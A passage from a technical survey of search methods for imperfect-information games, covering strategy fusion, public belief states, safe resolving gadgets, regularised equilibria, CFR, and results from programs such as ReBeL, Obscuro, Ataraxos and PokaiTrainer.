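Only the third reply is safe, because it stops the opponent from gaining by changing the coin. But the opponent's choice is outside the part of the game that the search is solving. A small error in the belief doesn't help either, since at b = 0.66 an exact solver always chooses tails.

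Searches for simultaneous-move games avoid this problem by putting both players' choices in one table and solving for them together, but in poker the choice that matters may have been made several bets earlier.

### Strategy fusion and non-locality

An information set is a group of states that a player cannot tell apart, so the player has to use the same strategy in all of them. The matcher's information set contains two states, covered heads and covered tails. In Kuhn poker, the information set of a player who holds the queen and faces a bet also contains two states, because the other player may hold the jack or the king.

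A common shortcut is to sample possible arrangements of the hidden cards, solve each one as if every player could see all the cards, and choose the move with the best average result. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1998) identified two problems with this approach in bridge card play.

Strategy fusion means using different strategies for states in the same information set. In the pennies game, a matcher who could see the coin would earn 1 from heads and 2 from tails. With heads showing 2/3 of the time, the average is 4/3, twice the true value of the game. If the matcher could take a certain 1 instead of playing, a search that makes this error would wrongly recommend playing. More samples would not help, because every sample contains the same error.

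Non-locality means that a node's value depends on parts of the tree that are not below it. Suppose the opponent receives a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and the player must guess its colour. The player wins 1 from the opponent for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. Before the player guesses, the opponent can look at the card and then choose to end the game, which earns the opponent 0.2 if the card is red and loses the opponent 0.2 if it is black.

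If the player guesses red with probability r, continuing earns the opponent 1 − 2r with a red card and 2r − 1 with a black one. At r = 0.4, these amounts are 0.2 and −0.2, the same as the payments for ending the game, so the opponent gains nothing by continuing. Any other r lets the opponent profit by continuing with one of the colours. If the two payments for ending the game are swapped, the right r becomes 0.6, even though the guess itself is unchanged.

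*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank et al., 1998) tested the sampling method on a large set of bridge problems. The method solved 66% of them, while a new algorithm called payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95%.

The same problem arises at the leaves of a search. Suppose the opponent in the pennies game looks only one move ahead and values each leaf by assuming that the matcher will choose heads with probability 2/3. Both leaves are then worth 2/3 to the matcher, so the search rates always showing tails as highly as any other strategy. But a matcher who noticed that the opponent always showed tails would choose tails too and earn 2 every time.

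Brown, Sandholm and Amos repair this in *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* by letting the other player choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. In the pennies game, the matcher can choose between always heads and always tails without seeing the coin. The two leaves are worth 1 and 0 under the first strategy, and 0 and 2 under the second. Solving this table gives the opponent's correct probability of heads, 2/3.

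### Public belief states

A public belief state combines the public history with the probabilities of each player's private information. To make these probabilities common knowledge, the search treats the players as if they announced their strategies, but not their cards. In Kuhn poker, for example:

1. At the start, the six possible deals are equally likely.
2. The first player announces a rule for every card, such as always betting with the king, betting with the jack a third of the time, and never betting with the queen.
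3. The first player looks at their card, follows the rule and bets.
4. Everyone updates the probabilities. The first player now has the king with probability 3/4 and the jack with probability 1/4.

With the payoffs given earlier, a second player who holds the queen gains 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0 chips on average by calling instead of folding. The search no longer has to look back at the bluffing rate, because the state already includes that rate's effect.

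A game with hidden information can be turned into one with perfect information, in which each move is a rule for choosing an action based on the player's private information, instead of a single action. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) credits Nayyar and colleagues with showing in 2013 that solving the new game also solves the original if all players share the same payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, the new game has the same value as the original, but its equilibrium strategies may not be equilibrium strategies in the original.

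In the pennies game, the opponent announces b, and the matcher can then earn the larger of b and 2(1 − b). The opponent minimizes this by choosing b = 2/3, which gives the correct value of 2/3. But the matcher can choose any reply, because the opponent can't change the announced strategy to punish a bad one.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the resulting strategies can be as exploitable as the game allows. In their example, the first player secretly chooses whether a game of matching pennies is fair or rigged. The second player either leaves with 0 or stays and picks a side. The first player then picks a side without seeing which side the second player picked. In a fair game, the second player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 otherwise. In a rigged game, the second player always loses 1.

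If both players announce their strategies, then in one equilibrium the first keeps the game fair and always picks heads, while the second stays and picks each side half the time. The first player doesn't rig the game because the second would then leave, and the second doesn't favour one side because the first would then pick the other. Without announcements, however, the first player can rig the game and win every time against the second player's strategy, and the second can always pick heads and win every time against the first player's.

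Public belief states can also be too large to use, because they have to include every arrangement that the players' common knowledge doesn't rule out. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that there are at most about 1.6 million such arrangements in two-player Texas hold'em, but there can be 10¹⁸ in Fog of War chess, which hides some of the opponent's pieces. They also show two positions that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think" reasoning.

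One search method ignores a position if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. This keeps the search small enough to run, but an ignored position can still affect the right strategy, so the method is not guaranteed to find that strategy in general.

### The resolving gadget

For large games, programs often compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and improve it during play. They do this by solving a subgame, which starts from all the states that share the current public information. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, introduced the first method that guarantees the new strategy will be no more exploitable than the blueprint. Their resolving gadget gives the opponent a chance to opt out before the subgame starts:

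1. For each information set in which the opponent could enter the subgame, calculate the most they could earn from there against the blueprint.
2. Draw a starting state, using the probabilities from chance and the player's own earlier strategy, but not the opponent's.
3. Let the opponent either stop and take the payoff from step 1 or continue into the subgame.
4. Solve this new game for an equilibrium. Use the player's part of the solution in the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else.

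Under the blueprint, the opponent already gains nothing by continuing, so the same must be true under an equilibrium strategy. However the opponent enters the subgame, it is then worth no more to them than before, so they cannot profit by changing their earlier play to reach it.

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they have seen or done. It requires the subgame to include every state consistent with the public information, the payoffs for stopping to equal the opponent's best-response values against the blueprint, and the solver to find an equilibrium of the gadget game. *Student of Games* (2021) describes how programs repeat this solving step at every decision. The guarantee continues only if each new solution builds on the previous one.

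Burch and colleagues also bound the error when the solutions are approximate. If the players have k information sets in total at the start of the subgame, re-solving both strategies adds at most (k − 1)ε_S + ε_R to the exploitability, where ε_S is the exploitability of the original subgame strategy in the full game and ε_R is that of the new strategy in the gadget game. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player can have 1,176 different hands after the first three shared cards, so k is 2,352 and the bound multiplies ε_S by 2,351.

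The guarantee does not ensure any improvement over the blueprint. Suppose the matcher's blueprint in the pennies game chooses heads half the time. It earns 0.5 if the coin shows heads and 1 if it shows tails, and these become the payoffs for stopping. Choosing heads more often would earn less than 1 against tails, and choosing it less often would earn less than 0.5 against heads. The blueprint is therefore the only solution. It guarantees 1/2, although choosing heads with probability 2/3 would guarantee 2/3. The gadget rules out this improvement because the matcher would earn less against tails, even though it would earn more against heads.

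Kubíček and colleagues give a more extreme example from rock-paper-scissors in their work on equilibrium refinements. A blueprint that always plays rock always beats scissors, and no other strategy does as well against scissors. The gadget therefore keeps this strategy, even though it always loses to paper.

### Choosing among the gadget's solutions

In other cases, the gadget has many solutions, and some are much better than others in the full game. Kubíček and colleagues use a version of matching pennies in which the matcher earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, but can also forfeit and lose 1. The blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads the other half, which earns 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails. A strategy that earns at least this much against each side is a solution of the gadget:

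| Strategy | Forfeit | Heads | Tails | Guaranteed payoff in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest minimum improvement | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nash equilibrium of the full game | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four are solutions because the opponent has no reason to continue into the subgame, so the matcher's strategy there doesn't affect the gadget's value. Kubíček and colleagues propose a refinement, called a gadget game sequential equilibrium, in which the opponent continues with a tiny probability that shrinks towards zero. Forfeiting then lowers the matcher's payoff, which rules out the blueprint. But if the probability is the same for heads and tails, every mixture of heads and tails remains a solution.

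They recommend setting these probabilities in proportion to how often the opponent's blueprint would reach each information set. They also prove that, for every ordinary solution, some refined solution with suitable probabilities does at least as well wherever the opponent can enter. In tests on three small games, refined solutions were often less exploitable than those from standard solvers, in some cases by more than 50%.

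The third strategy in the table comes from the max-margin gadget, which maximizes the smallest improvement over the blueprint. This strategy improves the payoff by 0.75 against both heads and tails. Because the blueprint does worse against tails, an equal improvement still leaves the matcher weaker there. The example shows how the max-margin gadget can exclude the best strategy, although researchers had widely considered it better than the resolving gadget.

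### Why smoothed equilibria help

A regularised equilibrium is an equilibrium of a game with an extra reward or penalty that depends on the players' strategies. One example is the logit equilibrium, which stochastic fictitious play approximates in a zero-sum table. In this case, each player receives a bonus equal to the entropy of their own strategy divided by the precision λ, and the other player loses the same amount.

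In the pennies game, this bonus leaves the matcher with exactly one reply to each belief b:

probability of heads = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(2 − 3b))).

A search can now work backward through the game with announced strategies. It puts this reply into the matcher's payoff, includes both players' bonuses, and finds the b that is best for the opponent. The results are exactly the logit equilibrium of the original game:

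| Precision λ | Opponent's probability of heads | Matcher's probability of heads | Matcher's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| 10 | 0.686 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 100 | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| No bonus | 0.667 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 0.667 |

The belief has to come from the same regularised equilibrium. At λ = 10, that equilibrium's belief of 0.686 leads the matcher to choose heads with probability 0.641, but the Nash belief of 2/3 leads to a probability of 0.5. The search also has to include the bonuses in the values it passes up the tree.

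Sokota and colleagues prove that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game if the regularised equilibrium is unique in every subgame. They show that the opening strategy in the announced game belongs to an equilibrium of the original game. Each later subgame has only one equilibrium, so its solution must agree with the equilibrium of the whole game. Repeating this argument move by move shows that the strategies found at each move together form that equilibrium.

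An entropy bonus of any size makes the equilibrium unique. In a game with T moves and m actions at each move, the average exploitability of the two players' strategies is at most T·log(m)/λ. For the pennies game at λ = 10, this bound is 0.139 and the actual average is about 0.023.

Regularisation also makes the strategy change smoothly with the belief. At λ = 10, raising b from 0.66 to 0.68 increases the matcher's probability of heads from 0.45 to 0.60, whereas an exact best response would jump from 0 to 1.

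Sokota and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker and a version of rock-paper-scissors, using a different solver from stochastic fictitious play. Without regularisation, the strategies remained highly exploitable in the original game. A fixed amount of regularisation made them less exploitable, and gradually reducing the regularisation brought their exploitability towards zero. In principle, the method needs no payoffs for stopping and lets a program search again at every move.

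### How far a regularised solution can move

The regularisation can also keep a strategy close to a reference, as piKL does with human play. Kubicek and colleagues, in their 2026 work on learning during play, give a bound on how far the solution can move. Let x₀ and y₀ be the reference strategies, with a Nash gap of ε, and let x and y be the equilibrium when each player pays a penalty of η times the KL divergence from their reference. Then

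D(x‖x₀) + D(y‖y₀) ≤ ε/η.

This follows from the fact that neither player would gain by returning to their reference strategy. Writing out these two conditions for a payoff table A and combining them gives

η[D(x‖x₀) + D(y‖y₀)] ≤ xᵀAy₀ − x₀ᵀAy,

and the right side is at most ε. A good reference therefore moves very little. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.2, the total divergence is at most 0.1.

They also prove that the new strategies have a Nash gap of at most ε + R√(4ε/η), where R is the largest payoff in absolute value. This bound is much weaker. With R = 1 and the same ε and η, it is 0.652, and reducing ε to 0.0001 lowers it to 0.045.

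Both bounds require the reference to stay fixed. In experiments on the modified pennies game and rock-paper-scissors, a fixed reference kept the solution close to equilibrium, but with a moving reference it drifted towards an exploitable best response. The proofs also treat a strategy as a plan for the whole game, while neural networks usually output separate action probabilities at each information set.

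The bound on the Nash gap applies only to the game that the program solves. If that game is a subgame with a fixed belief about the opponent, exploitability in the full game can be higher. In the pennies game, suppose the reference is the matcher's equilibrium strategy, but the program believes that the coin shows heads with probability 0.65 instead of 2/3:

| Penalty weight η | Matcher's probability of heads | Exploitability in the full game |
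|---|---|---|
| Infinite (stay at the reference) | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.609 | 0.058 |
| 0.05 | 0.424 | 0.243 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

Every change in this table improves the matcher's expected payoff in the subgame but makes the strategy more exploitable in the full game. A stronger penalty limits this increase in exploitability, whereas the resolving gadget would prevent it by letting the opponent reconsider which side of the coin to show.

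## How well do programs search when information is hidden?

Search programs have beaten top human players at poker, Fog of War chess and Stratego. In two-player poker, a program can keep a probability for every hand each player might hold. The other two games have far too many hidden possibilities for that, so newer programs work with a sample of them. Search improves a trained network's play modestly in Stratego and much more in competitive Pokémon.

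### Regret at each information set

Many of these programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. CFR runs regret matching separately at every information set. In each round, the regret for action a grows by

Σ_h p(h)[u(h, a) − u(h)],

where the sum covers every state h in the information set. Here u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a at h, and u(h) is the expected payoff from their current strategy. The weight p(h) is the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to h. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach h, which explains the word "counterfactual".

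Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, faces a bet, and calls half the time, while the first player bets with both the jack and the king. The jack-queen and king-queen deals each have probability 1/6. With the payoffs given earlier, calling is worth 3/6 − 1/6 = 1/3 more than folding, and 1/6 more than the current mix. The regret for calling rises to 1/6 and the regret for folding falls to −1/6, so the second player always calls with the queen in the next round.

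If the first player now stops bluffing, each round adds 1/6 to the regret for folding. After two rounds the totals are equal, and the second player again calls half the time.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies under CFR approach a Nash equilibrium, with a gap of at most a constant times T^(−1/2) after T rounds. But an ordinary round of CFR passes through the whole game tree, so in large games programs have to stop at some depth and estimate the values there.

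### Learning values from solved subgames

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, did this with a program called ReBeL, which searches over public belief states. Its training works as follows:

1. Build a subgame of limited depth from the current public belief state. In poker, it covers one betting round.
2. Run many rounds of CFR. In each round, work out what the current strategies imply about the players' hands at every leaf, then use a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand under those beliefs.
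3. Average the values at the root over all the rounds, and train the network to predict them.
4. Pick one of the rounds at random, follow its strategies to a leaf, and repeat from there until the game ends. One player acts at random a quarter of the time, so that the network also learns about unusual positions.

The leaf values change whenever the strategies change, so the search can account for bluffing rates set earlier in the subgame. With an idealised network, the error in the learned values is at most a constant times T^(−1/2).

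In a real match, the program can't calculate the true beliefs because they depend on the opponent's unknown strategy. ReBeL instead picks a random round of its own solution and calculates beliefs as if everyone had followed the strategies from that round. Brown and colleagues proved that, with accurate values, this produces approximate equilibrium play on average, without the extra stopping payoffs of a resolving gadget. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the search may sometimes recommend rock with certainty, as long as the program plays rock about as often overall as an equilibrium player would.

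ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (standard deviation 0.069) over 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A big blind is the larger forced bet. The training data had to come from self-play. In a smaller version of poker, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

### Fictitious play as the inner solver

Brown and colleagues also tried an improved version of fictitious play in step 2. It is optimistic, like the variant described earlier, and gives later rounds more weight. They tested it on Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher bids on how many dice in total show a given face. The table gives exploitability after 1,024 rounds of each solver, and the figures for ReBeL are upper bounds.

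| Dice per player | Fictitious play, whole game | CFR, whole game | ReBeL with fictitious play | ReBeL with CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with 4 faces | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| One with 5 faces | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| One with 6 faces | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Two with 3 faces | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

When run on the whole game, fictitious play left more than ten times as much exploitability as CFR. Inside ReBeL the difference was much smaller, probably because errors in the learned values limited both solvers. Fictitious play was therefore usable, though it did worse than CFR in every test.

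### Growing the tree during the solve

ReBeL builds each subgame in full before solving it. Student of Games, published in 2023, starts with a small tree and alternates between running rounds of CFR and adding nodes. It decides where to add them by walking down from the root, choosing actions partly from the average strategy and partly from a formula like AlphaZero's. The same method could play chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

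Both programs still depend on the players' common knowledge. In Texas hold'em, ReBeL's network takes 2,652 probabilities as input, one for each of the 1,326 hands that each of the two players might hold. In Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, a similar list would be far too long.

Obscuro, the program by Zhang and Sandholm, never builds that list. It keeps only the positions consistent with its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each search. It adds these to the tree from its previous move and uses the knowledge rule described earlier to leave out positions. It then grows the tree while solving it with a faster form of CFR.

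When Obscuro adds nodes, one player explores while the other follows its own current strategy. The search still finds an equilibrium given unlimited time, because a position that neither player would choose to reach can't affect the result. Obscuro gets its leaf values from Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine that evaluates positions as if both players could see the whole board.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength, and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player on chess.com. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware. The match against the top player took two days, which left a night to study the first ten games.

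Zhang and Sandholm also tested parts of the program separately:

| Comparison | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Against a version without limits on randomising | 70.2% |
| Against a version that keeps some strategies fixed from the previous move | 58.0% |
| Against a version in which both players explore | 53.3% |
| Against a version with a simple evaluation formula | 81.9% |

The first result is surprising for a game that requires mixed strategies. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only if its solution appears safe. These limits may remove bad moves that still have some probability in an unfinished solve. But the opponent in that test didn't adapt, so the result doesn't show how well Obscuro would perform against someone who had studied its habits for longer.

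The version with the simple formula still scored 55.0% against the previous best program, so Obscuro's strength doesn't come only from Stockfish. More thinking time also helped, but with diminishing returns. Doubling it from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth gave a score of 56.4% against the version with less time, while doubling it from 8 seconds to 16 gave 52.3%.

### One update per move

Stratego hides even more. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, which allows over 10³³ arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a program called Ataraxos that doesn't try to solve the position at all. It makes one small improvement to its trained policy before each move:

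1. Sample possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from a network trained on self-play.
2. For each legal move, play out 40 moves from the sampled positions, with the trained policy choosing for both sides after the first move.
3. Average the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q(a) for each move a.
4. Draw the move from a new policy π, where π(a) is proportional to [e^(q(a)) ρ(a)^α π₀(a)^β]^(1/(α+β)).

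Here π₀ is the trained policy and ρ is a nearly uniform random policy. The weights α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 keep the new policy close to both. Without ρ, the rule would be the piKL rule from Diplomacy, with a precision of 50 and the trained policy in place of human play.

For example, suppose the trained policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and ρ treats them equally. If the second move is worth 0.02 more, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.63. If the values are equal, the probabilities hardly change.

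Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, an earlier DeepMind program that didn't search, cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Top human players were still stronger than DeepNash.

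### Training during the game

Kubicek and colleagues continue training the network during play rather than updating it only once. At each decision, the program generates possible sequences of past actions, plays games from the resulting states and updates its policy. After every full game it restores the original network, because changes that help in one position can worsen play in others. For safe solving, a small temporary network learns when the opponent would stop or continue in the resolving gadget.

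Kubicek and colleagues tested this in small versions of Goofspiel, poker and Battleship, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Extra training helped weak policies in all three games. But the gadget version slightly increased the exploitability of the strongest policies in Goofspiel and poker. The researchers suggest that the solves were too short and the estimates too noisy to improve on a policy that was already close to equilibrium.

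In a larger version of Battleship, the program trained further from the current position and won over 80% of games against an opponent that spent the same additional time training from the start of the game. A single update like Ataraxos's brought only a small gain. The experiment did not test Ataraxos itself, and the program's advantage over a single update may not carry over to Stratego.

### Payoff tables with hidden information

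*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that uses a payoff table at each node to play a game with hidden information, the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon. Each player secretly chooses four Pokémon from a team of six and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose simultaneously from about 100 actions each, and a single pair of choices can lead to hundreds of random outcomes.

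The program treats each turn as a Bayesian matrix game. Let w stand for one possible choice of the opponent's four Pokémon, and b(w) for its probability. There are 15 possibilities at the start and at most 6 once the first two Pokémon appear. The opponent knows w, so they can use a different strategy x₂ʷ for each possibility, but the program must use the same strategy x₁ for all of them. The value of the turn is

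max over x₁ of min over x₂ of Σ_w b(w) Σ_a x₁(a₁) x₂ʷ(a₂) U_w(a₁, a₂),

where a is a pair of actions and U_w(a₁, a₂) is the average value of the states it can lead to.

Using a single x₁ avoids strategy fusion, the error that would come from solving a separate table for each possibility.

PokaiTrainer solves these games with CFR and grows its tree in a similar way to Student of Games. It assumes that the opponent knows the program's hidden choices. This makes its strategy cautious, but also prevents the program from taking advantage of what the opponent doesn't know.

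PokaiTrainer won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets (59%) against people on a public website. Its opponents had an average Elo rating of about 1320. The program's own rating briefly reached 1492 but usually stayed between 1350 and 1400, so it is a good player but not a superhuman one. Increasing its typical thinking time from 2.7 to 23 seconds barely changed the share of sets it won, from 58.7% to 60.0%, although the slower settings had scored 59.6% against the faster ones when copies of the program played each other.

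Yu also replaced CFR with decoupled UCT, which doesn't compute an equilibrium, and gave it ten times as many iterations. Decoupled UCT won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the CFR version. But an adversary that could see the program's strategy and hidden information won 83.6% of its games against decoupled UCT and only 49.6% against CFR, which exposed a serious weakness in decoupled UCT that wasn't visible in ordinary matches. The adversary used only a local best response, so one that planned further ahead might also do better against CFR.

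### Search with partners in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give limited hints. SPARTA, a method by Adam Lerer and colleagues, adds search to a policy the team has agreed on in advance. In its simpler form, only one player searches. Because this player knows how their partners choose hints, they can estimate the probability of each hand they might hold. For each possible action, they simulate the rest of the game with everyone following the agreed policy, then choose the action with the best average score. With accurate simulations, this can't lower the team's expected score, because the agreed action is always one of the options.

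This becomes more complicated when a second player also searches. Suppose the players have agreed to give a certain hint only when a card is safe to play. If one player's search leads them to use the hint for something else, a partner whose search assumes the agreed meaning will wrongly conclude that the card is safe. Partners can avoid this by reproducing one another's searches, but that takes much more computation.

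In the Hanabi version of Ataraxos, each player instead makes one limited update to the shared policy. Sokota and colleagues measured how often teams achieved the maximum score of 25 over 10,000 games:

| Team size | Nobody searches | One player searches | Everyone searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 84.8% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 77.7% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 39.2% | 58.1% |

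Every additional searcher improved the result, which suggests that small updates leave the players' hints understandable. The average scores set records for all four team sizes. But all the players shared the same trained policy, so the results don't show how well the program would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

### What search adds to a trained policy

Sokota and colleagues compared Ataraxos with its own trained policy in three other games. The games included Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against a team of two.

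| Game | Measure | Trained policy | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Elo rating | 2095 | 2218 |
| Barrage Stratego | Score in 50 games against Niemeijer | 55% | 67% |
| *Dou dizhu* | Average points against PerfectDou, the previous best program | 0.152 | 0.199 |

The Elo difference in Stratego would normally mean a score of about 67% in a direct match, but the heavy randomising in Stratego can make Elo ratings misleading. Searching takes about 1.26 seconds per move, compared with 0.004 seconds for the policy alone. In Barrage, each series had only 50 games, so luck could explain the improvement. On the other hand, Niemeijer played the policy first and had learned some of its habits before facing the search.

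Search helps PokaiTrainer much more. A simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material won 71% of its games against the trained policies, and every version with search beat its own policy used alone. Pokémon has hundreds of species, moves and items, and a small network may not learn well how they interact. A search can calculate the effects of a particular combination directly from the rules.

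Obscuro has no trained policy to compare with. For the other programs, search helps less when the policy is already good. In Hanabi, the gain was largest for teams of five, where the policy was weakest, and in the small games of Kubicek and colleagues, it disappeared for some of the strongest policies.

### Why fictitious play does little of the solving

Speed is one reason to use CFR rather than fictitious play, as the Liar's Dice results show. Another is that fictitious play produces a usable strategy only as an average over rounds, whereas CFR's latest strategy can be mixed, and Obscuro plays from it directly. Using the latest strategy helps when the tree keeps growing, because an average would include rounds from earlier, smaller trees.

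Averaging is also awkward for neural networks, since averaging two networks' parameters doesn't generally average their strategies. Ataraxos trains with a policy-gradient method, which gradually raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. A penalty keeps the policy from changing too quickly or losing its randomness too early. According to Sokota and colleagues, this removes the need to average past policies.

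A program that makes only one update also has to play its first response, even if that response is extreme, whereas fictitious play would average many such responses. Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the trained policy during search, which is the same as setting β to 0. The update was then a softmax response with a precision of 500, close to an exact best response to the program's own play. The program's Elo rating fell to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved without search.
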